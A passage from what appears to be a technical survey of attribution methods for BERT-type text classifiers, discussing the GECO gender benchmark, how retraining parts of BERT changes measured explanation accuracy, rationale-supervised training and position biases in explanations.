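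Wilming, Budding and colleagues knew that a feature can determine the label yet show no association with it, because its effects cancel out. They considered such situations artificial and rather irrelevant in practice. That may be reasonable for many medical measurements, but negation can create these situations in ordinary language. They acknowledge that in some image tasks the information may lie entirely in the relationships between features, and they leave a better definition for later. The published version of *GECOBench* also acknowledges that a test of single features misses interactions.

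Later work that Haufe co-wrote already goes beyond the definition. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct an example with two independent signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a noise term *d*:

*x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d*, *x*₃ = *d*

The label is positive if the two signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. None of the three features is associated with the label by itself, because a positive *s*₁ goes with a positive *s*₂ half the time. Gjølbye and colleagues nevertheless count *x*₁ and *x*₂ as important and only *x*₃ as a suppressor. LIME, Kernel SHAP and the gradient all give *x*₃ substantial importance, while Gjølbye and colleagues' extension of Pattern gives it almost none.

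Statistically, "not" and the noise feature *x*₂, a suppressor, look much alike. Neither is associated with the label by itself, and each becomes informative once another feature is known. Counting a feature as important if it belongs to a combination that predicts the label better than its parts do would therefore bring both back into the ground truth, because "not" and "good" together determine the label, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ together predict it better than *x*₁ does alone.

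Gjølbye and colleagues can separate the features in their example because they wrote the formulas and know that *x*₃ is only noise. Nobody has such formulas for natural text, so a definition based on association is safest for tasks in which single words are enough to identify the label, as they are in GECO.

### Building the GECO sentences

Wilming and colleagues took their sentences from plot summaries on Wikipedia. They started with the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, an online archive of mostly older works, and collected the Wikipedia articles about them. More than 5,000 paragraphs gave them over 19,500 candidate sentences, which they filtered with a grammar-analysis program and then by hand. A sentence had to meet these conditions:

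- Its main verb is in the third person singular, like "touches".
- Its subject is a person, whether a named character, "he" or "she", or a noun such as "sister".
- It has at most 30 tokens and ends with a full stop.
- It is complete, concerns the plot and doesn't duplicate another sentence.

The final collection has 1,610 base sentences, each of which appears in two datasets. In the subject-only dataset, the annotators changed only the words that indicate the gender of the sentence's subject. In the all-words dataset, they changed every gender word, including those for other characters. Each dataset contains three versions of every base sentence, or 4,830 sentences in total, with 3,864 for training and 966 for testing.

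The changes follow fixed rules. A character's name becomes "he", "she" or "they", "son" becomes "daughter" or "child", and "king" becomes "queen" or "monarch". Wilming and colleagues tried to automate this with GPT-4, but it identified names, genders and human subjects inconsistently, especially for the subject-only dataset. Four annotators therefore did the work by hand, each reviewing every sentence, and settled disagreements by discussion.

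The annotators' rate of disagreement wasn't measured, on the grounds that the replacements follow from the rules. This reasoning is convincing for the all-words dataset, but in the subject-only dataset an annotator also has to decide whether a "her" refers to the subject or someone else, which can take some judgement.

Wilming and colleagues chose old novels because their plots tend to follow traditional gender roles, which a classifier with biases from pre-training can react to. Their example is the sentence "She prepares dinner in the kitchen while he is outside fixing the car." In the all-words dataset, one version would have "she" in both places and another would have "he" in both. "Kitchen" and "car" would appear equally often with every label, so neither word would help predict the label.

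A biased classifier might still treat "kitchen" as a sign of a female sentence. A faithful attribution method would then highlight "kitchen" and lose mass accuracy. A method that highlighted "kitchen" when the classifier ignored the word would lose just as much. Wilming and colleagues concede that developers can't easily tell a flaw in the model from other artefacts using such highlights.

### One sentence in six versions

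The sentence "She touches the heart of her Aunt" shows how the two datasets differ. The gender words each dataset controls are in bold.

| Version | Subject-only dataset | All-words dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Female | **She** touches the heart of **her** Aunt. | **She** touches the heart of **her** **Aunt**. |
| Male | **He** touches the heart of **his** Aunt. | **He** touches the heart of **his** **Uncle**. |
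| Non-binary | **They** touch the heart of **their** Aunt. | **They** touch the heart of **their** **Parent's Sibling**. |

"Heart" appears in all six versions, so knowing only that a sentence contains it leaves the chance of each label at one third. "She" appears only in the female versions, so it identifies the label. "Aunt" is uninformative in the subject-only dataset, where it appears with all three labels, but it identifies the female version in the all-words dataset. Highlighting "aunt" in the same sentence can therefore be an error in the subject-only dataset and correct in the all-words dataset.

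The subject-only task is harder because "Aunt" also appears in the male version, so a classifier has to identify which words refer to the subject, not just detect female words.

This also creates a small mismatch between the ground truth and the property that is supposed to justify it, because the ground truth marks only the words that the annotators controlled, and these are not always the only words associated with the label. For example, in the subject-only dataset, the male version of "She thinks he is kind" would be "He thinks he is kind", and the annotators would mark only the first "he". But "he" is more common in male sentences across the dataset, so it is associated with the label wherever it occurs. A method that gave some importance to the second "he" would be consistent with the property but still lose mass accuracy.

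### What the balance check can detect

Wilming and colleagues also checked the datasets for gender imbalance. For each sentence, they counted the pairs made up of one gender word and one other word. In the subject-only versions of the example, counting only pronouns as gender words, there are two gender words and five others, or ten pairs in each version. They then divided the total for one gender by the total for all three:

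bias(female) = *C*(female) / [*C*(female) + *C*(male) + *C*(non-binary)]

Here *C* is the number of pairs in all sentences with that label. A perfectly balanced dataset would score one third for each gender. The all-words dataset scored about 0.33 for each. The subject-only dataset scored 0.36 for male, 0.33 for female and 0.30 for non-binary. Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to labelling errors and to the gender words for other characters, which stay the same in all three versions.

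The check is rather weak because it compares only totals. If "kitchen" appeared only in female sentences and "car" appeared just as often but only in male ones, the totals could still be equal, even though both words would predict the label. The way the sentences were constructed is a better guarantee, since every base sentence appears once with each label, so words like "kitchen" and "car" appear equally often with both.

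Wilming and colleagues also computed the correlation between each word and the label, which is a more direct check. "He", "she", "his" and "her" consistently had the highest correlations in both datasets. This confirms that the pronouns are strong clues to the label, but a correct ground truth also requires that the unmarked words give no clue.

### The verb also gives away the label

One unmarked word, the verb, does appear to be associated with the label. "She touches" and "He touches" become "They touch" in the non-binary version, so a classifier can identify a non-binary sentence from "touch" alone, or rule out that label from "touches".

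| Verb form in the example | Female | Male | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| touches | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| touch | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Before reading the verb | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the statistical association property, the verb therefore belongs in the ground truth of all three versions. Nearly every base sentence has a verb that changes with "they", because the filter kept only sentences whose main verb is in the third person singular.

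Wilming and colleagues describe the altered pronouns as the only words associated with the label, and they don't appear to mark the verb. Their data description gives the male sentence "Paul loves his dog" as a sample entry, with the marks (1, 0, 1, 0), so "loves" gets a zero. If the non-binary entries follow the same rule, the ground truth leaves out a word that the classifier could use to predict the label perfectly.

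The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a method assigns 0.3 of the attribution for "They touch the heart of their Aunt" to "They", 0.3 to "touch", 0.2 to "their" and 0.05 to each of the other four words. Its mass accuracy is 0.5 if the verb is unmarked and 0.8 if it is marked. The random baseline also rises, from 2/7 to 3/7. The female and male versions are affected too, since a classifier may correctly treat "touches" as evidence against the non-binary label.

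The balance check can't detect this, because "touch" and "touches" each count as one ordinary word and the totals stay the same.

The marking rule may date from an earlier design with only two labels. The dataset has three labels, but the description of its files lists only female and male sentences, 3,220 in each dataset, which is two versions of every base sentence. With those two labels the verb never changes, so leaving it unmarked is correct. For the three-label task, an experimenter could mark the verb in every version. Putting the sentences in the past tense would also remove most of the problem, since "touched" goes with "she", "he" and "they".

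## Retraining parts of BERT and the effect on measured accuracy

With GECO, experimenters can change only the classifier and keep the sentences and marked words the same. In an experiment published in January 2026, Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT on the same sentences and ran the same attribution methods on each model. They found that mass accuracy depends on which parts they trained, and they attribute this to gender bias that BERT picked up in pre-training. Their measurements support the finding much better than they support this explanation.

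### The six models

Five of the six models are copies of the smaller BERT, in the version that ignores capital letters. The sixth is a small network trained only on text from GECO. Each accuracy is the average of five training runs with different random seeds. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

| Model | Embedding | Attention | Head | Learning rate | Accuracy, all words | Accuracy, subject only |
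|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (BERT-ZS) | fixed | fixed | fixed | none | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| Head only (BERT-C) | fixed | fixed | retrained | 0.01 | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| New embeddings (BERT-CE) | retrained | fixed | retrained | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Fine-tuned embeddings (BERT-CEf) | fine-tuned | fixed | retrained | 0.01 | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Full fine-tuning (BERT-CEfAf) | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | retrained | 0.000005 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
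| Small model (OLA-CEA) | retrained | retrained | retrained | 0.01 | 99.5% | 85.1% |

The zero-shot model had no training on the task and serves as the baseline for relative mass accuracy. Its classification accuracy is puzzling because pre-training doesn't produce a head for telling genders apart, and guessing among three equally common labels would be right 33% of the time. Either pre-trained BERT separates the versions even through an arbitrary head, or the predictions came from another source, such as BERT's ability to fill in masked words. This matters for any ratio that uses the model as its baseline, because attributions for a meaningless output would be meaningless too.

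The small model has one attention layer instead of twelve, and its embedding vectors have 64 numbers instead of 768. It went through the training data 200 times, compared with 20 for the BERT models. On the subject-only data, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across five runs, which could come from four runs at about 92% and one below 60%.

Wilming and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, separately for each model. They aimed to get every trained model past the same accuracy threshold, roughly 80%, rather than to train them all in the same way. The resulting learning rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000. Tuning and final training together took 464 runs, averaging 68 seconds each.

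Models that meet the same threshold can still differ in accuracy. The four trained BERT models are within 1.1 percentage points of each other on the all-words data, but on the subject-only data the head-only model mislabels 9.8% of the sentences, about eight times the fully fine-tuned model's 1.2%.

### The methods and the two baselines

The experiment covers eight attribution methods: the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, DeepLift, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, LIME and Kernel SHAP. When a method scores each coordinate of a token's embedding, Wilming and colleagues sum the scores and take the absolute value of the result. For the plain gradient, the software takes absolute values before the sum by default, so the token's score is the L1 norm of its gradient.

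They compare these methods with random scores and with the variant of Pattern that ignores the classifier. This variant scores each word by the covariance between the label and the word's tf-idf weight. The tf-idf weight is high when a word is frequent in a sentence but rare in the other sentences. A word's score is the same in every sentence and for every model.

This covariance baseline is closer to an upper limit than to a competing method, because it measures the association between words and labels directly from many labelled sentences. An attribution method uses only one sentence and a classifier, and the classifier may rely on other words or on only some of the marked ones.

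### Which methods and models scored highest

Most methods have a mass accuracy below 0.25 on the subject-only data, but many exceed 0.25 on the all-words data. Part of this difference comes from the random baseline, which is higher on the all-words data and can exceed 0.25 in short sentences.

Integrated gradients outperforms random scores by the largest margin on every BERT model and both datasets, followed closely by LIME and Gradient SHAP. In an earlier version of the experiment, the other five methods were about as good as random scores, or only slightly better, on the subject-only data. No method does as well as the covariance baseline on any BERT model.

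Almost every method scores higher on the small model than on BERT, and the small model's scores are similar on the two datasets. Gradient × input, which did poorly on BERT, is the best method on the small model and almost matches the covariance baseline.

On the all-words data, the two BERT models with trained embeddings and fixed attention layers have the highest mass accuracy of the BERT models, ahead of both the head-only model and the fully fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning trains the most layers, but in the earlier version it scored about as low as training the head alone. This doesn't fit well with Wilming and colleagues' description of the result as a dependence on the number of layers trained.

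The scores for individual sentences vary a lot between models. In one female sentence, gradient × input gives a high score to "she" when the model has new embeddings, but to the name "Bella" when the model is fully fine-tuned. Several methods give some of the attribution to the full stop.

### How the results changed between 2024 and 2026

The earlier version, a preprint from June 2024, used only male and female sentences and had no zero-shot model. The table shows how accuracy changed between the two versions.

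| Model | All words, 2024 | All words, 2026 | Subject only, 2024 | Subject only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 99.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| New embeddings | 98.7% | 99.8% | 86.3% | 96.6% |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | 98.0% | 99.8% | 86.6% | 97.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 99.4% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Small model | 95.7% | 99.5% | 77.7% | 85.1% |

In 2024, Wilming and colleagues wrote that they could hardly see a reliable trend across the training stages. The only clear result was the advantage of trained embeddings on the all-words data. In 2026, using relative mass accuracy, they reported a consistent pattern on both datasets. The new measure alone can't have created this pattern. For any one method and dataset, it divides every model's score by the same number, so the order of the models stays the same unless the ratios were averaged sentence by sentence. The pattern on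 the subject-only data must therefore come from the new sentences or the newly trained models.

Better classifiers may partly explain why the subject-only data showed a reliable trend in mass accuracy in 2026 but not in 2024. The two models with trained embeddings were about three points less accurate than the head-only model in 2024 and six to seven points more accurate in 2026.

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, compared networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs with networks pre-trained on magnetic resonance scans. The accuracy of the explanations rose strongly with the accuracy of the classifier, so they repeated the analysis with five models of similar accuracy for each kind of pre-training and each degree of fine-tuning. Among these, the models pre-trained on scans consistently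 had better explanations. The same check would be useful for the subject-only sentences.

The result on the all-words data is better supported. The models with trained embeddings had higher mass accuracy than the head-only model in both versions, although their classification accuracy was slightly lower in 2024 and slightly higher in 2026. The 2024 data also had no non-binary sentences, so the verb couldn't reveal the label. Neither classification accuracy nor the unmarked verb can therefore explain the advantage in mass accuracy.

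### The case for gender bias

Wilming and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of bias from pre-training. If an attribution method gives weight to "kitchen" in GECO's balanced sentences, the reason is probably an association left over from pre-training. Mass accuracy rises when training changes the embeddings, so the embeddings must hold much of the bias. The small model, which had no pre-training, has the highest mass accuracy.

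They also mention a second reason for low scores, that attribution methods give importance to suppressor variables. But they use bias to explain the differences between the training stages.

The argument has some support. Other researchers have found gender stereotypes in word embeddings, and the scan study shows that pre-training data can affect the accuracy of explanations. A weight on "Bella" could also come from pre-training, where BERT would have learned that Bella is a woman's name.

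Full fine-tuning is harder to explain this way. It trains both the embeddings and the attention layers, which could learn to ignore "kitchen". If training on balanced data removes bias, the fully fine-tuned model should have at least as high a mass accuracy as the models with trained embeddings alone. The tiny learning rate could explain the result, because the embeddings may have hardly moved. But then the models differ in learning rate as well as in which parts of the network were trained.

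The preprint also directly measures gender bias in the models' outputs, and the models rank differently on this measure than on mass accuracy. For each pair of sentences, Wilming and colleagues computed the difference between the probability of the correct label for the male version and for the female version. The table shows the average difference on the all-words data, in percentage points, next to the models' ranking by mass accuracy.

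| Model | Average difference in output | Place by mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.81 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | 1.07 | 2–3 |
| New embeddings | 1.60 | 2–3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.17 | 4–5 |
| Head only | 1.78 | 4–5 |

The fully fine-tuned model treats male and female sentences most alike, but its mass accuracy is among the lowest. The small model, which had no pre-training, treats them less alike and has the largest gap in accuracy between them, at 97.5% for male sentences and 93.9% for female ones. A network can evidently treat the genders unequally without having learned to do so in pre-training.

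This measure compares whole sentences, so it doesn't show whether a model reacts to "kitchen". A very confident model will also have small differences, because all its probabilities are close to 1. So the table doesn't refute the bias explanation, but it rules out the most obvious way to confirm it.

Another test in the preprint replaced each model's head with BERT's original head for predicting masked words. The resulting scores for male and female sentences did not differ strongly, but both rose when the embeddings had been trained. Wilming and colleagues interpret this rise as a change in bias, though it could equally well mean that the model had become more familiar with sentences from plot summaries.

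They also compared the attribution scores of matching words, such as "she" in one version and "he" in the other. The scores differed significantly for most methods and training schemes. These differences may come from the attribution methods rather than from pre-training. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran six attribution methods on four BERT-type models and GPT-2. For GECO and two other datasets, they checked whether the explanations were equally faithful, robust and simple for male and female texts. They found gaps that persisted even when they trained models solely on unbiased data, and they conclude that the attribution methods are mainly responsible.

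That conclusion weakens the assumption that any asymmetry left on a balanced dataset must come from pre-training. It doesn't directly explain why mass accuracy differs between training stages, because it is about gaps between the sexes, measured partly with deletion tests.

### Another explanation: the deciding words change most

Another possible explanation, which Wilming and colleagues did not test, is that training the embeddings strengthens the gender words and leaves old associations largely in place. When the attention layers are fixed, the model can learn the task only by changing its head and its word vectors. "She" always appears with the same label in the all-words data, so every example pushes its vector in a consistent direction. But "kitchen" appears equally often with every label, so the pushes on its vector largely cancel out.

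A toy example shows why mass accuracy can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "female" by adding one contribution per word, and an attribution method reports these contributions exactly.

| Word | Before training the embeddings | Old associations removed | "She" strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| cleans | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
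| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| kitchen | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Mass accuracy doubles in both cases. In the last column, "kitchen" still adds as much to the female score as it did before training. The higher mass accuracy is measured correctly, because "kitchen" now makes up 10% of the total instead of 30%. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that training had erased the stereotype, because in a sentence without a gender word, "kitchen" would still raise the female score as much as before.

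The effect should be especially large for gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLift and Gradient SHAP, which multiply by a factor that contains the word's embedding. The plain gradient lacks this factor and, in the toy classifier, is the same for every word, so its mass accuracy would be 0.25 in all three columns.

The evidence for this is mixed. Wilming and colleagues report that training the embeddings changes the scores drastically for some methods but not for all, as one would expect if the extra factor matters. However, in the preprint the models rank in the same order for every attribution method, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, which don't multiply by the embedding, so the factor can't be the whole explanation. LIME's attributions would still change if "she" came to account for more of the output, so these results don't rule out the broader idea.

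This explanation also has to account for full fine-tuning, and the difference in learning rates helps it do so. The all-words training set has 3,864 sentences, which makes 121 batches of 32, or about 2,400 steps over 20 rounds of training. If Wilming and colleagues used Adam, the usual optimiser for BERT, each step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. A coordinate of the vector for "she" could then move by about 0.012 in total under full fine-tuning, but by 0.01 in a single step in the model with fine-tuned embeddings.

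The fully fine-tuned model must therefore do most of its learning in the attention layers. All words share those weights, so a change that makes the network respond more strongly to "she" may also change its response to "kitchen". Each word vector belongs to one token, so training only the embeddings lets the model strengthen the gender words separately from everything else.

On the subject-only data, unmarked words may also help the fully fine-tuned model classify correctly. To label "She touches the heart of his Aunt", a classifier has to identify "She" as the subject, and the verb and word order help it do so. Full fine-tuning gives the highest accuracy on this task, perhaps because the attention layers learn to use such clues. If so, a faithful attribution would put weight on unmarked words such as the verb, which would lower its mass accuracy.

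The small model is also weak evidence for either explanation, because it not only lacks pre-training but also has far fewer weights than BERT and only one layer that combines information across words. Gradient × input is exact for a linear model, so it probably works better on a shallow network than on a deep one, regardless of pre-training. A fair comparison would need either a full-size BERT trained only on GECO, which might not learn the task, or a small model with pre-training.

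### Experiments that could settle it

The model with fine-tuned embeddings has the same attention layers as the original BERT, so its word vectors can be swapped with the pre-trained ones. One test could restore the pre-trained vectors of all the unmarked words, keep the trained vectors of the gender words, and measure mass accuracy again after retraining only the head. Restoring the vectors of the gender words instead, and keeping the trained vectors of the unmarked words, would provide a check.

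| Experiment | If old associations keep scores low | If stronger gender words raise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the pre-trained vectors of unmarked words | the gain disappears | the gain remains |
| Restore the pre-trained vectors of gender words | the gain remains | the gain disappears |
| Pre-train BERT on gender-balanced text, then train only the head | mass accuracy rises | mass accuracy stays low |

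Wilming and colleagues have published the trained models, the attribution scores and the code for the version with two labels, so other researchers could start with the first two experiments. If half the gain remained after each exchange, both explanations would be partly right.

An even simpler check is to use the published attribution scores to compare different kinds of unmarked words, since mass accuracy treats them all alike, whether they are "kitchen", "the" or a full stop. If training the embeddings reduces bias, the weight should fall much more on words with a stereotyped gender than on neutral words. If it falls by the same proportion everywhere, the gender words have probably just become stronger.

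The last experiment in the table would take the most compute but is also the most direct. An experimenter could swap the genders in half of the pre-training text, so that "kitchen" appears equally often near "he" and "she", and pre-train a second BERT on the result. Wilming and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 to pre-train models with a known, artificial bias. Both BERTs would then go through the same training stages, with learning rates that move the embeddings by similar amounts and with models matched for accuracy.

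### Why planted words give a different ranking

Integrated gradients is the most consistent method on the GECO sentences, but it did poorly when Bastings and colleagues planted nonsense tokens. Even with its best settings, it was far behind the norm of the gradient. On GECO, the plain gradient is among the weaker methods, even though it uses the L1 norm, which worked well on planted tokens.

Precision depends only on the order of the scores, while mass accuracy depends on their size. A norm is rarely close to zero, so it tends to give every word a noticeable share. In integrated gradients, positive and negative coordinates can cancel out, leaving an unimportant word with a score near zero.

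Suppose a sentence has ten words and only one of them is marked.

| Method | Marked word | Highest unmarked word | Each of the other eight | Precision at 1 | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.41 |

Integrated gradients has higher mass accuracy than the gradient norm, even though only the gradient norm finds the marked word. Both research groups could be right about these two methods.

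Wilming and colleagues take absolute values, which probably adds to the difference because it would hide the sign errors that some methods seem to make on planted tokens.

These differences don't explain everything. On planted tokens, integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than gradient × input. The software that Wilming and colleagues used also defaults to a zero baseline, yet they found that integrated gradients clearly beats gradient × input. The two groups may have applied the method at different points in the network. Shrinking the vectors before BERT's first normalisation makes little difference. If they are shrunk after it, the attention layers receive smaller and smaller vectors, and the average gradient can differ a lot from the gradient at the original vectors.

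The classifiers also differ, since Bastings and colleagues trained all of BERT, whereas three of the four trained BERT models in GECOBench have fixed attention layers. Wilming and colleagues didn't check which words their classifiers use, so the unmarked words that the gradient highlights may sometimes be words the classifier uses.

In both tests, gradient × input does badly on BERT and very well on a shallower network (an LSTM with single planted tokens in one test, and the small model trained on GECO in the other). This suggests that the network's depth or design has a large effect on which method works, and that a ranking from a small network shouldn't be used to choose a method for BERT.

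The planted-token result is more relevant to a developer looking for a simple word shortcut in a fully fine-tuned BERT, because that developer reads from the top of the list. The GECO result is more relevant to someone who wants most of the highlighting to fall on words associated with the label. Computing precision from the published GECO scores would show how much of the disagreement comes from the metric alone.

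## Other changes in training and architecture

Besides retraining the embeddings, developers also train classifiers on human rationales, switch to newer or smaller models, or repeat the training with another random seed. These changes can also affect the measured accuracy of a classifier's explanations. If the score changes while the attribution method stays the same, the classifier may have come to rely on different words, or the method may have become better or worse at detecting the same words.

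### Training on human rationales

The most direct way to raise agreement with human rationales is to train for it. Ordinary training minimises the classifier's error on the labels. Rationale-supervised training adds a second term:

*L* = *L*_label + λ · *L*_rationale

The second term measures how far the classifier's attention or attribution scores are from the marked words, and λ sets the term's weight. Suppose annotators marked only "dull" in "The plot is dull", and the classifier's attention on the four words is (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5). The target is (0, 0, 0, 1), so the average absolute difference is 0.25. Training reduces this difference by moving attention to "dull". The classifier needs the marks only during training.

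Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether adding a loss on the last layer's attention makes classifiers more accurate. They used BERT, ModernBERT, and two models that read only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo, and trained each model three times on each of 14 tasks. The added loss raised average F1 in about half the cases: six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most when it had to recognise arguments on topics missing from its training data, where its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

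The gains came mainly on texts where the unmarked words strongly influenced the prediction. This would fit a classifier that had learned to ignore distracting context, but Kamp and colleagues didn't check whether any attribution method agreed better with the rationales after training.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* does check this, on 2,762 news sentences, half of them biased. Experts had marked fewer than two tokens per biased sentence on average. The added loss was the squared difference between these marks and the last layer's attention from the classification token, rescaled from 0 to 1. The table gives agreement as ROC-AUC, where chance is 0.5. Gradient × attention multiplies each attention weight by the output's gradient with respect to that weight.

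| Model | Attention, ordinary training | Attention, with rationales | Gradient × attention, ordinary training | Gradient × attention, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 0.523 | 0.476 | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| BERT, larger | 0.554 | 0.487 | 0.621 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.492 | 0.575 | 0.687 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.661 |

BERT's last-layer attention agreed less with the experts after training that was meant to align the two. The rescaling may be part of the reason, because it always gives some token a value of 1. Unbiased sentences have no marked words, so if the loss also applied to them, the model could minimize it by concentrating attention on any single token, such as the separator.

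The weight λ = 0.5 was chosen because it raised the smaller BERT's agreement for gradient × attention from 0.623 to 0.658 on the validation sentences, but agreement fell slightly on the test sentences. With λ = 5, the classifier's F1 on the validation sentences dropped from 0.818 to 0.764, and agreement fell as well.

The circuit test mentioned earlier measures how much a small set of attention heads restores the classifier's behaviour after the marked words have been masked. With rationale training, these heads restored more in the smaller RoBERTa, about the same in the smaller BERT, and the same or less in the two larger models. In the larger RoBERTa, agreement with the experts therefore rose without any improvement on this test. However, the test is only loosely related to faithfulness, since it measures how concentrated the computation is rather than whether a highlighted word affected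 the output.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* reports a small but more consistent gain on HateXplain. It adds a separate output layer to RoBERTa that predicts which tokens annotators marked and shares all lower layers with the hate-speech classifier. The adversarial term discourages these shared layers from encoding which group a post is about. The table shows agreement as the area under the precision–recall curve.

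| Training | Accuracy | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Labels and adversarial term | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The loss doesn't act directly on integrated gradients or SHAP, so the rise of 0.03 in both is less likely to be superficial than a rise in supervised attention would be. But the experiment doesn't test faithfulness. The label-only RoBERTa's accuracy is 69.2% in the main comparison and 74.8% in this experiment. This unexplained difference is seven times the accuracy gain from rationales, which makes it hard to be confident about small improvements.

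### When a classifier only learns to look right

A classifier can lower the rationale loss without changing what it relies on. A loss on last-layer attention constrains only the final mixing of information between words, and by then the vector at "dull" already contains information from the other words. The classifier can attend to the position of "dull" and still use information from "plot".

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this by comparing the attribution method used in the loss with methods not used in training. They trained a RoBERTa-type classifier on film-review sentences with 15 random seeds. In one version, they added a loss on last-layer attention. In another, they used attention rollout, which covers all layers, and constrained the rationale loss to stay close to its minimum. The table shows agreement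 with the marked words, where 50 is chance. ALTI and DecompX trace how each token's vector contributes through the layers.

| Scores from | Ordinary training | Loss on last-layer attention | Loss on rollout, forced low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
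| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The loss on last-layer attention more than doubled that attention's agreement score, while the scores of three of the other four methods barely changed. The best explanation is that the classifier learned to produce attention that scores better without much change in how it makes predictions. Measuring only the supervised attention would have made the loss seem far more effective than it was.

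Lowering the rollout loss raised agreement for every method, including gradient × input, which doesn't use attention weights as scores. This is good evidence that the classifier came to rely more on the marked words. The classifier also became worse at its task, and its F1 on the test sentences fell from 94.4 to 91.1. On full film reviews, which it hadn't seen in training, agreement for gradient × input rose only from 58.1 to 59.3, so most of the change didn't carry over to longer texts.

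The attention loss did improve F1 on those reviews, from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer of the 15 runs did badly. Earlier work had attributed such improvements to greater reliance on the marked words. But Ferreira and colleagues found that the classifiers that relied more on those words were less accurate on new kinds of text, so the improvement probably has another cause.

A developer who trains on rationales should therefore check agreement between attributions and human rationales using an attribution method that the training loss doesn't use. If training does change which words the classifier relies on, the human rationales become a better approximation of those words, but the attribution method itself doesn't become more faithful.

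### BERT and ModernBERT on random labels

Attribution methods can also favour certain words or positions regardless of the task. To measure this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences of 20 randomly ordered tokens, with one of two labels assigned to each sequence at random. There was nothing to learn, and both models stayed at chance. Since no token was informative, an unbiased method should give its top score to each position equally often over many texts.

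They ran six attribution methods on ten training runs of each model and recorded which token got the highest score. The table gives the distance between the observed distribution and a uniform one, averaged over the methods. Zero means no preference and 1 is the maximum.

| Tokens in the sequences | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
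| Commas and full stops | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks, each used once | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

On average, ModernBERT's explanations have position preferences that are weaker than or equal to BERT's, but stronger preferences for particular tokens. ModernBERT represents positions differently, is somewhat larger and was pre-trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters.

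The choice of attribution method affects position preference at least as much. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient's position preference on the commas and full stops is 0.66, compared with 0.07 for LIME, and the gradient strongly favours the first token. Both methods explain the same classifiers on the same texts, so the model alone can't cause the difference. The gradient has the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and data.

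It is harder to show that the gradient is wrong, because a classifier that has learned nothing may still respond very slightly to its first token, and the gradient could be measuring that response correctly. Deletion tests can't determine whether it is, because removing any token hardly changes the output. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods.

Kamp and colleagues also tested the task of distinguishing texts about causes and effects from other texts, which both models learned almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and the study used every order of them so no position was more informative than another. BERT's top-scoring word still came from the last sentence slightly more often than it would under an even distribution, especially in texts with no causal statement. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even distribution was 0.11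 for SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

Such preferences can distort a ground-truth test when the marked words tend to appear in the same place. Every GECO sentence ends with an unmarked full stop, and many begin with a marked pronoun. A preference for the end of the text would therefore lower mass accuracy on GECO, and a preference for the beginning would raise it, without any change in what the classifier relies on. Random scores don't correct for this, because they don't depend on position. Bastings and colleagues inserted planted tokens at random positions, which removes most of the problem.

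### Model size and overfitting

An earlier benchmark suggests that some methods work better on smaller models. In a Czech master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, Bartička (2023) tested seven models, each trained five times. Four were BERT models of different sizes, trained on film-review sentences in which people had rated the sentiment of each word. The table shows how often the word with the highest attribution was also the word rated most strongly in the direction of the label. With random scores, this happened in about 6% of sentences.

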